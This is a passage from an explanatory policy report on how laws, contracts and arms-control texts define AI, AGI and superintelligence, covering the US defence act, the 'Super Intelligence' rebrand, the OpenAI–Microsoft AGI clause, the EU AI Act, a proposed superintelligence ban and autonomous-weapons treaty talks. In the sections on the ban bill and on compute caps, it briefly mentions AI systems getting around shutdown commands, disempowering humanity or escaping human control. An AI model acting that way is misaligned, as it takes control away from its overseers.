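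| EU AI Act | A "general-purpose" model, with further duties above a compute threshold | The developer at first, then the European Commission | Documentation, safety testing and possible fines | Creates duties |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill | AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks | A new federal agency | A ban, destruction of the system and prison terms | Would create duties |

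### A committee to study AGI

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year to set defence policy. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The section that requires this, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), mentions AGI four times but does not define it. It takes its definition of AI from the act for 2019. That definition includes any artificial system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, so it arguably covers a Phalanx gun in automatic mode.

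The deputy defence secretary leads the committee together with the country's second-highest military officer, and its other members include the deputy heads of the armed services. It has six tasks:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or achieve AGI
- forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, from frontier models to computer chips modelled on the brain
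- assess how adversaries may use AI, including any attempt to develop AGI
- analyze how advanced or general-purpose AI in military networks would affect future commanders
- develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, including people's ability to override it
- find ways to defend against an adversary's use of advanced AI

The first task is ambiguous even without the reference to AGI. If "existing" means existing whenever somebody reads the act, a system leaves the category as soon as a company builds it. If it means existing when the act passed, the leading models of late 2026 are already in the category.

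The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met, though the Pentagon does not have to announce either step. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on its plans.

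The act gives the committee no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due, and they worry that its senior members will leave the work to subordinates with less authority. They also think the committee could push the Pentagon to plan for problems it would otherwise neglect.

For now, the missing definition doesn't affect companies or soldiers, because none of them has to do anything when AGI arrives, but it could affect the committee's report. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's description, under which an AGI matches or exceeds people's cognitive abilities "across any task". A committee that used this definition would probably treat AGI as a future problem, while one that used Chen and colleagues' definition might conclude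 that both the United States and its adversaries already had it.

Congress tied some of the act's firmer duties to facts that are easier to check. Section 1532 prohibits the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek or from countries such as China and Russia, with some exceptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). An official can usually find out who made a model without knowing how intelligent it is. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons, and officials know whether they have signed a waiver.

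A legal trigger can be checkable and still miss important systems. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess every "major" AI system by January 2028, meaning any system that at least 500 people in the department use each year and that is not solely for research or testing. A model that helped 30 officers plan air strikes would fall below this threshold. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems might have few users.

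### A new name for the same systems

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The change followed a vote among his social media followers, not a technical milestone. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

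The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever an existing statute defines as AI. The statutory definition, which Giella (2026) quotes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. The system doesn't have to match a person at anything or do more than one task. A spam filter qualifies because it predicts which messages are junk, and a chess program because it decides on moves.

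Every system that is AI under the statute is Super Intelligence under the order, and no other system is. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the order also leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged. A company that had no duties under federal AI law on 28 September still had none on 30 September, even if the government now called its product super-intelligent.

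This could change if Congress adopts a new definition. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose one, along with possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November. No proposal appears to have become public by early December, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately. If Congress replaced "AI" in older statutes with a term that covered only the most capable models, those statutes would no longer apply to spam filters or most other software they cover today.

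On 13 November, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office supports the Maven Smart System, the targeting and intelligence platform that once included Claude. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office also got a new logo and web address, while its existing programmes, tenders and partnerships continued. The software was the same as before the renaming, although the office's head, Cameron Stanley, said that the department had "moved beyond experimental prototypes".

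Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website named only two officials, fewer than earlier versions had. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of Maven, and an anonymous source said that the previous director had left the post. The office's new name did not require it to remove officials' names from the site, and their removal makes it harder for Congress and for soldiers who use Maven to know who is accountable for it.

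A day after the federal order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued his own in response. It directs state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ...". *Gavin Newsom desafía a Trump* (Carrasco, 2026) reports that Newsom argued a new name neither reduces the technology's risks nor improves its regulation. His announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), also mocked the White House, so politics clearly played a part.

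Keeping the old term can also prevent doubt about which software a law covers. On the same day, Newsom signed laws on AI, including one that forbids employers to rely only on AI when they discipline or dismiss a worker. If state officials began to call the same software "SI", an employer might wonder whether the law still covered it. Dickey expects that organizations will have to manage two sets of terms, which may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others.

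Federal agencies already mix the terms "AI" and "SI". The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects on one list in the announcement had "AI" in their names. Giella also quotes Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, who predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a model that had reached, or was close to, superintelligence. If he is right, "SI" could cover a spam filter in a federal report but have this narrower meaning in a bill.

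### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Much more money depended on the label in the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft, which began investing in OpenAI in 2019. Microsoft's licences covered the technology that OpenAI built before AGI, but not AGI. OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived, using the charter's definition, which refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could therefore decide when Microsoft's rights to new technology ended, using a test with no agreed method of measurement.

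In 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled. Profits are much easier to estimate than generality, but this threshold does not measure intelligence. A narrow system that was very good at placing advertisements might reach it, while a brilliant model would not if OpenAI gave it away.

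In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Verification would end OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until verification or 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032, even for models built after AGI. The companies did not say in the announcement who would sit on the panel or what test it would use.

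The panel would have had to resist pressure from both companies. Microsoft received 20% of OpenAI's revenue, according to press reports. In a year when OpenAI took in $30 billion, a verdict of "not yet" would have been worth $6 billion to Microsoft. OpenAI would have had a reason to favour a broad definition such as Chen and colleagues', while Microsoft would have had a reason to insist on a perfect score on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Experts could have defended either choice, because the dispute would have been partly about how strict the criteria should be.

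The companies revised the deal again in April 2026 and largely removed this problem by replacing a judgement about intelligence with dates and a sum of money, which both sides could check. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technological progress. Microsoft keeps its rights to models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era" five months later, but by then such a statement no longer put Microsoft's income at risk.

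### General-purpose models in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models but does not mention AGI. It defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of product. This is a much lower bar than AGI, because a model can meet it without matching a skilled adult at most tasks.

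"Significant generality" is vague, so the European Commission issued guidelines in 2025 with a rough test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. But a model that can only play chess or transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training exceeded that threshold.

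The EU's AI Act requires a developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU to document how it built and tested the model, give information to companies that use the model in their products, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

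The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

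A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as the model's abilities or number of users. The number of operations is a proxy for capabilities that are hard to measure. It may be a poor proxy, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, without waiting to test the finished model.

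The Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, regardless of its abilities. The radar-hunting munition is exempt, and so is the swarm-directing model when an army uses it only for fighting. If police later used the same model to search for a missing person, even temporarily, the Act could apply to that use.

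The exemption is less clear for the general-purpose model inside a military system, because it refers to AI systems and a company may sell the same model to law firms, hospitals and armies. The company would still have the duties that come with its civilian sales, including safety tests if the model was large enough, but the army would have no duties under the Act for the weapon it built around the model. European law could therefore require more documentation for a chatbot that drafts letters than for a swarm of armed drones running on the same model, although other laws, including humanitarian law, would still apply to the drones.

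### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill with the strictest consequences of the five cases, though it is not law. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported in September that the bill would ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models.

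Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarize its two definitions of artificial superintelligence. A system would qualify under either one:

- It has, or somebody can easily modify it to have, abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks.
- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

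The first definition is much easier to meet than Bostrom's, because a system that only matched people could qualify. The bill would therefore ban much of what researchers call AGI. Chen and colleagues might say that frontier models already meet this definition, while Hendrycks and colleagues could point out that GPT-5 scored only 57%. In their summary, Sanders and Casar do not say which people to use for comparison or how many tasks count as a "broad range".

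The new agency would supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. If current models qualified, that would include software that many people use at work every day. A person who tried to violate or get around the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the government dissolves it.

Without the words "can easily be modified", a developer could avoid the ban by selling a capable model with a poor harness. But a developer cannot foresee every harness that customers will write, and a prison sentence could depend on the meaning of "easily", another vague word.

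The second definition is closer to the danger that worries the bill's supporters. It does not require breadth, so it could cover a system that was very good at cyberattacks and manipulation but could not do unrelated tasks such as writing poetry. Nobody can run a realistic trial of overthrowing the government, so the agency would have to infer from narrower tests whether a system could do it. Sanders and Casar also want the agency to look for particular dangerous capabilities, such as getting around shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks. Examiners can test for those in a controlled setting without first deciding whether the model is superintelligent.

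The bill's "superintelligence" and the "Super Intelligence" in the president's order are almost the same term, but they refer to very different kinds of systems. If Congress mistakenly used the order's definition in the bill, the ban would cover spam filters and the Pentagon's targeting software.

### When vagueness does harm

These cases give some support to the idea that a vague term is harmless until money or the use of force depends on it. OpenAI and Microsoft could leave AGI undefined while OpenAI earned little. As the sums grew, they tried a profit figure, then a panel, and finally dates and a cap. Anthropic had always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare", but the grey areas in that phrase became a serious problem only when the Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses.

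However, a vague term can influence decisions before any payment or dispute depends on its meaning. The Pentagon's committee could warn that an adversary is close to AGI, and officials could use that warning to ask for money. Pentagon programmes compete fiercely for funding and attention, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, so each would have a reason to interpret "AGI" in its own favour. Members of Congress might then vote for a larger budget without realizing they disagreed about what the adversary was close to building.

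Lawmakers and officials also reuse definitions written for other purposes. Section 1535 takes its definition of AI from a defence act passed seven years earlier. The "Super Intelligence" order takes a different one from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinates federal research. A broad definition does little harm in a research law, where it mainly lets more projects take part, but it could do a lot of harm in a ban. If the Pentagon's committee adopts a loose definition of AGI for its report, lawmakers may later copy that definition into a law with penalties.

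A vague term is not always harmful when money depends on it. The EU has rules for AI models with "significant generality", a term hardly more precise than "AGI", and a company that ignores them can face a large fine. But the European Commission has published a rough numerical test, developers of the largest models can argue that theirs are exceptions, and companies can challenge a decision in court. A developer with a borderline model can therefore get some idea of its duties before selling it.

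A criminal ban needs more precision than that, because people have to know in advance what they could be imprisoned for. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand. If Congress passed the bill by Sanders and Casar, the new agency could reduce this risk if, before any prosecution, it published its tests, the people it used for comparison and the scores that counted as a match.

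## What an intelligence threshold would do to autonomous weapons rules

A treaty on autonomous weapons needs precise wording too, because governments have to agree on what to give up and then judge whether the others have done so. Limiting the treaty to highly intelligent weapons would narrow it and exempt guns like the Phalanx, but the treaty would then depend on a property that researchers have no agreed way to measure.

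### Why arms control succeeds or fails

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre compare past attempts to limit weapons and attribute the results to desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how much states want a limit, which depends on a weapon's military value compared with its "perceived horribleness", including cruelty to soldiers, harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting the political order. Feasibility is whether states can make restraint work. It depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can obey it, whether they can check on one another, and how many of them must take part.

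Military value usually outweighs concern about the suffering a weapon causes. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet most of the world has renounced chemical weapons while nuclear disarmament remains unachieved. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable militarily.

They also find that complete bans have held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain bombed only military targets. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler launched the Blitz, and the restraint ended. A rule that permits some attacks is easy to break by accident, and the other side may not believe it was an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union did manage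 complicated limits on missiles, but only two countries had to agree, and the limits applied to building weapons in peacetime.

A clear rule can still fail if its drafters guess wrong about the technology. Before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles. At Ypres, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the wording technically allowed. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers avoids this problem by leaving out technical details such as a laser's power. It bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and it has worked so far. This approach would work poorly for a general-purpose model, because its developers did not design it for any particular use.

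### Judging a weapon from the outside

Autonomy is difficult to verify because most of it is in the software. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one of the same kind. An observer may see a vehicle's sensors but not the algorithm that uses them. Inspectors could examine the software, but they might learn of weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, and the owner could install an update as soon as they left. Devices that monitor the software continuously would catch the update, but they might also set off an alarm about an innocent update on the eve of a war.

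States could instead limit something visible. If they fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Several Cold War treaties worked this way, limiting whole classes of missiles instead of only the nuclear-armed ones. But such a ban would also cover drones flown by people, which both armies in Ukraine rely on heavily. The treaty would be easier to verify, but far fewer states would want it.

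Another option is to regulate behaviour that other states can observe, such as how an autonomous warship acts near other ships. This works only where somebody is watching, and a software update can change the behaviour overnight.

An intelligence threshold would make verification harder still. Observers can sometimes infer autonomy from what a weapon does. For example, an armed drone that keeps finding new targets while its radio link is jammed probably has no pilot. But observers would learn little about the drone's intelligence from watching it attack, because a narrow program and a general-purpose model can both fly a drone into a lorry.

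### Three draft prohibitions

Suppose that negotiators are choosing between three simple prohibitions:

- A function ban would forbid states to have any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once somebody has activated it.
- An intelligence ban would forbid such a weapon only if it is highly intelligent or keeps learning in the field.
- A predictability ban would forbid the use of such a weapon if the people responsible cannot predict and control its effects.

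The table shows whether each would ban the four example systems and what it would do to existing weapons.

| System | Function ban | Intelligence ban | Predictability ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-hunting munition | Yes | No | In some places, such as a city with radars on inhabited buildings |
| Ship defence with an automatic mode | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Target-proposing model, with a person approving each target | No | No | No |
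| Swarm-directing model | Yes | Probably | Yes, unless its operators confine it tightly |
| Weapons already in service | The Harpy, the Phalanx and similar missile defences | Few or none that are publicly known | Perhaps some that search large areas for a long time |

The function ban is the clearest of the three and would require militaries to give up the most. Dozens of navies and armies would have to remove the automatic mode from their missile defences, and their crews would have to approve each shot, perhaps with several missiles approaching at once. The ban would also cover landmines unless the drafters excluded them.

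The intelligence ban's effect on the swarm-directing model depends on which half of the wording applies. A frontier model would count as highly intelligent on many tests. If the drafters relied on learning alone, the swarm might escape the ban, because a model's training normally ends before its release. The model's harness could still keep notes during a battle. After finding rockets in two lorries with green tarpaulins, the model might write down that such lorries carry rockets and start attacking others like them. The swarm would have changed how it chooses targets without any retraining of the model, and its owner could still claim that it does not learn.

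A broad definition of learning, by contrast, could cover too much. The Phalanx gun tracks its own bullets with radar and corrects its aim as it fires. If the definition counts that as learning, the rule could ban a weapon that the intelligence threshold was supposed to allow.

Whether the predictability ban covers a weapon depends on where and how people use it, so the ban works better as a rule about use than about possession. An inspector could not enforce it by visiting a warehouse. The ban also needs a sensible reading of "predict", because a commander cannot know which radar the munition will attack but can limit its search and then check the worst possible outcome.

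The same reasoning could allow some uses of the swarm, such as up to ten attacks on tanks in a stretch of desert over the next hour, if its operators set those limits and the model could not change them. But if they only told it to clear a valley of enemy forces, they could not foresee what it would attack or how.

None of the three drafts covers the model that proposes targets, because each applies only to weapons that act without a person. An army could avoid all three by having an officer approve targets within seconds. States that worry about this would need a separate rule on how much time and information the officer must have.

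### The case for an intelligence threshold

Militaries rarely give up weapons that already protect them. Lamberth and Scharre think it may be easier to ban weapons that militaries do not yet rely on, and states have successfully banned blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed in advance. A ban based on intelligence would leave every naval gun in place and mainly affect systems that nobody has yet deployed in large numbers, before commanders came to depend on them.

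The threshold would also direct attention to the machines that people find hardest to predict. A model that makes its own plan could pursue a goal by means its commander never considered, and reviewers have no record of its use comparable to the decades of experience navies have with the Phalanx. The same is true of a weapon that learns whom to attack.

A narrow ban might also attract countries that would reject a wide one. There is some evidence for this from China, which has called autonomous weapons "unacceptable" only if they fit its very narrow 2018 list.

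For the other major powers, the evidence points the other way. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the American delegate praised the expert group's new characterization of autonomous weapons, which has no intelligence threshold, as flexible and clear. The Russian delegate saw no convincing arguments for any additional restrictions or prohibitions, and thought that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia was objecting to new rules as such, so making the rules narrower does not answer its objection.

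The leading AI powers may also value the most intelligent weapons most highly. Lamberth and Scharre observe that many militaries regard AI as a "game-changing" technology and may therefore hesitate to restrict it. A country with no advanced AI industry would lose nothing by signing an intelligence ban, while the United States and China would give up weapons in which they have an advantage over almost every other country.

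### The case against it

A ban based on an intelligence threshold might not remove any weapons from service. That is not a decisive objection, because the ban on blinding lasers also came before those weapons were in wide use. But people worry about autonomous weapons partly because of attacks that simple machines can already carry out, and the ban would not prevent those attacks. It could even reduce the pressure for other rules, because every government could declare, as the British did in 2017, that it had no such weapons.

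Governments would also have a strong reason to describe their systems as narrow. If inspectors came to examine the swarm-directing model, its owner could show them a version with a harness that restricts it to one task, then restore the full harness the next day. Even honest governments might disagree about the result, because they could prefer different tests.

The threshold would be hard to keep in the right place as AI improves. If negotiators in March 2026 had defined a highly intelligent weapon as one whose model scores at least 50% on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, the ban would have seemed remote, because no frontier model then scored even 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had passed 50%. A government could have joined the treaty without giving up anything, then found six months later that a routine software upgrade would make its drones illegal. Drafters could avoid this by defining "highly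 intelligent" as more capable than any present system, but the threshold would then rise with the technology, and the ban might never apply to an existing weapon.

A more basic problem is that an intelligence ban might not protect civilians. In Li and colleagues' written scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed the law of war far more often than three small models did, yet a ban could forbid a swarm that ran on Claude and allow one that ran on a small model. Written scenarios are a poor substitute for combat, and both swarms may be unacceptable. Still, a rule that allows the system that breaks the law more often, because it is less intelligent, needs a justification other than protecting civilians, such as a fear of what very capable machines might do beyond the battlefield. The argument for restricting weapons that learn whom to attack is much stronger, and it does not require measuring intelligence.

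### The exemption in the cluster munitions treaty

States have used a technical threshold in a weapons ban before, in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. The convention forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs called submunitions over a wide area. Many submunitions fail to explode and go on killing people for years. Lamberth and Scharre include the convention among the absolute bans that have succeeded partly because they are simple.

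The ban is absolute, but the definition is not simple. Under Article 2, a weapon does not count as a cluster munition if it meets all five of these conditions:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each has a design for detecting and engaging a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it does not go off as intended.
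5. Each has an electronic feature that makes it harmless if that mechanism fails, for example when its battery runs out.

The German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS meet the conditions. Both are artillery shells that each release two submunitions above the battlefield. A submunition scans the ground for an armoured vehicle as it falls, fires if it finds one, and otherwise destroys itself.

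A function ban could easily cover these shells, at least when the gunners have not identified a particular group of vehicles. The gunners choose the area, but the submunition finds the vehicle. The Convention, however, makes this ability to find a single target one of the conditions for being legal. Its drafters were comparing the shell with weapons that scatter bombs blindly over a field, and a submunition that picks its own target is an improvement on those.

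The exemption helped countries that owned such shells, including Germany, France and Sweden, to join the Convention and give up the older kind. The largest military powers, the United States, Russia and China, stayed out, and from 2023 the United States supplied cluster munitions to Ukraine. The American CBU-105 bomb also uses sensors to find vehicles, but it carries 40 small warheads and does not meet the exemption's conditions. An exemption can therefore bring in states that own the exempted weapons without persuading those that want the banned ones. This precedent gives little reason to expect that an intelligence threshold would attract the major powers.

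Critics feared that a technical exemption would become a loophole. Their recent example was the M85, a submunition with a self-destruct fuse. Manufacturers claimed a failure rate of about 1% or less, but after the 2006 war in Lebanon, clearance teams found that closer to 10% had failed to explode. Campaigners worried that the newer electronic devices would also perform worse in combat than claimed, and that a sensor might not distinguish an armoured vehicle from a civilian one.

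The five conditions answered the first worry fairly well because they do not rely on a promised failure rate. One type of British artillery shell carried 49 M85 submunitions, each weighing about a third of a kilogram, so it broke the first two conditions however well the fuses worked. If both submunitions in an exempt shell failed, they would leave two unexploded objects instead of dozens. The second worry remains because none of the conditions requires the sensor to recognize civilians.

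An intelligence threshold resembles this exemption only superficially. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions but cannot measure a model's intelligence so directly. Most of the exemption's conditions also make the weapon less dangerous to people who later walk across the field, whereas a low intelligence score does not make a weapon safer. A closer equivalent would exempt an autonomous weapon if it attacked only objects such as incoming missiles or military radars, had a short maximum search time, let a person switch it off and could not change its own target list. Inspectors could check some of these conditions from the hardware, such as the size of the fuel tank, but would need access to the software to check the target list.

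### Prohibiting some systems and regulating the rest

Diplomats call a similar idea the two-tier approach. A treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and allow the others under conditions. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the group's session on 3 September, Switzerland's delegate described it as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others".

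The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the expert group that meets under the CCW, shows how this could work. Its first tier prohibits the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also prohibits the use of autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires, which is close to the predictability ban.

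The second tier requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the weapons that remain. Under the draft, states should provide this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, keeping the weapon within a defined perimeter, and making sure that somebody can deactivate it in time or that it will disable itself. They should also make sure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human involvement, "including through real-time machine learning". That wording is better than a ban on learning in general because it would let the Phalanx correct its aim but stop the swarm from adding green tarpaulins to its target list, whether by retraining or by taking notes.

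The International Committee of the Red Cross would divide the tiers differently. In a working paper for the August session, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would restrict all others to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. This would exclude a bridge or school that becomes a military objective because of how an army uses it.

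The Red Cross's version gives sensible results for the four examples. It would allow the radar-hunting munition and the ship defence under conditions, and the target-proposing model would stay outside the treaty as long as a person actually made the decision. The swarm-directing model would be illegal if it hunted people. A swarm that attacked only tanks could be legal, but its operators would have to replace the broad goal with limits on time, place and number of attacks. An inspector might be able to tell from a drone's warhead or target list that it is suited to attacking people, although the same small drone can often hit either a soldier or a vehicle.

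Lamberth and Scharre's history gives reason to doubt the second tier. Rules that allowed aerial bombing in some places but not in others broke down, and an army under pressure would be tempted to extend a weapon's search area by a few kilometres. The first tier, at least in the December draft, mostly prohibits what humanitarian law already forbids, so a state that considers its weapons lawful could join without changing anything. The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people would go further than existing law and give armies a simpler rule to follow.

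### What the agreed text leaves out

The text that the expert group adopted in September 2026 is weaker than the December draft. It sets no intelligence threshold and lacks several provisions on learning and predictability that were dropped in the final week.

A paragraph in the December draft called on states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. The group's chair removed it on 3 September, explaining that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, and that "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil, Cuba, New Zealand and others regretted the deletion. Without the paragraph, the text does much less to limit which weapons states may own, and Lamberth and Scharre found limits of that kind easier to keep.

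According to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, Chile's delegate complained that the new draft had dropped explainability, though it still required systems to be predictable, reliable and traceable. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes, and that the report the group finally adopted mentions none of these four qualities. It also omits ethical considerations and the design and development of weapons.

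The limit on learning seems to have been dropped at the last moment. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate was still explaining on the final day how her government understood a paragraph on mission parameters. At the preparatory meeting a week later, France listed limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters among the missing elements.

The text keeps some of the substance in other words. The chair told the same meeting that the risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch says the text calls for human judgement and control and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. France considers that the text still follows the two-tier approach. A commander who cannot foresee what a swarm will attack would have trouble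 satisfying these provisions, so the missing word may matter less to lawyers than to engineers, who would have had a specific property to test.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the text. According to Jurist, they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They did not authorize negotiations on a binding treaty. States will decide whether the instrument should become a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is complete.

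Most of the CCW's 128 members wanted more. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, counted 66 of them among the states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Human Rights Watch put the figure at 70 in September. Halfway through the conference, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although Jurist describes the 98 as supporting or open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort for a binding protocol. They and their supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not written for automated decisions about targets.

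The CCW works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opposing binding rules on a short timetable. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and in September its delegate had asked for several years of further work, with technical subgroups and exchanges about how each state applies the law. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

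Other governments took positions in between. China said in September that it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate acceptable to all. India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatizing new technologies. Turkey had stated on record that the expert group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

These positions differed on whether new law is necessary and whether it should be binding, and none depended on how intelligent a weapon is. An intelligence threshold would have narrowed the treaty that the United States and Russia oppose, but neither country's delegates asked for a threshold in their September statements.

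The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement in a deeply divided world. The ICRC (2026) regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots warned that the delay puts civilians at risk. People who would accept a voluntary text can take some comfort from Lamberth and Scharre's history. They find that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on its success, and that states mostly comply because they fear that others will respond in kind. States broke binding rules on gas in the First World War, while an informal arrangement to limit missile exports has had some success. But clear wording would matter in either kind of agreement, and the deletions in September made the text less specific.

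Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside the CCW, where no single government could block a treaty. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums, because the major military powers take part in the CCW. The cluster munitions treaty came from such a split. In November 2006, a CCW review conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate about those weapons, and Norway invited willing governments to separate talks. They adopted the treaty 18 months later, without the United States, Russia or China.

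## Agreements to restrict general intelligence itself

The rules under discussion in Geneva apply to weapons, but some researchers want states to restrict the most capable AI systems whether or not they are used in weapons. These researchers fear that such a system could escape human control or give one country power over all the others. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

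No agreement restricts general intelligence itself, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have taken up the risks of AI. Worry about a possible catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. The US government now uses that term for all AI, so the dialogue may not be about superintelligence in the technical sense.

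### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would restrict systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks that the worst risks come from the combination, and that a system lacking one of the three is easier to manage. AlphaFold is intelligent but narrow, for example, and a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. He sets a threshold for each property:

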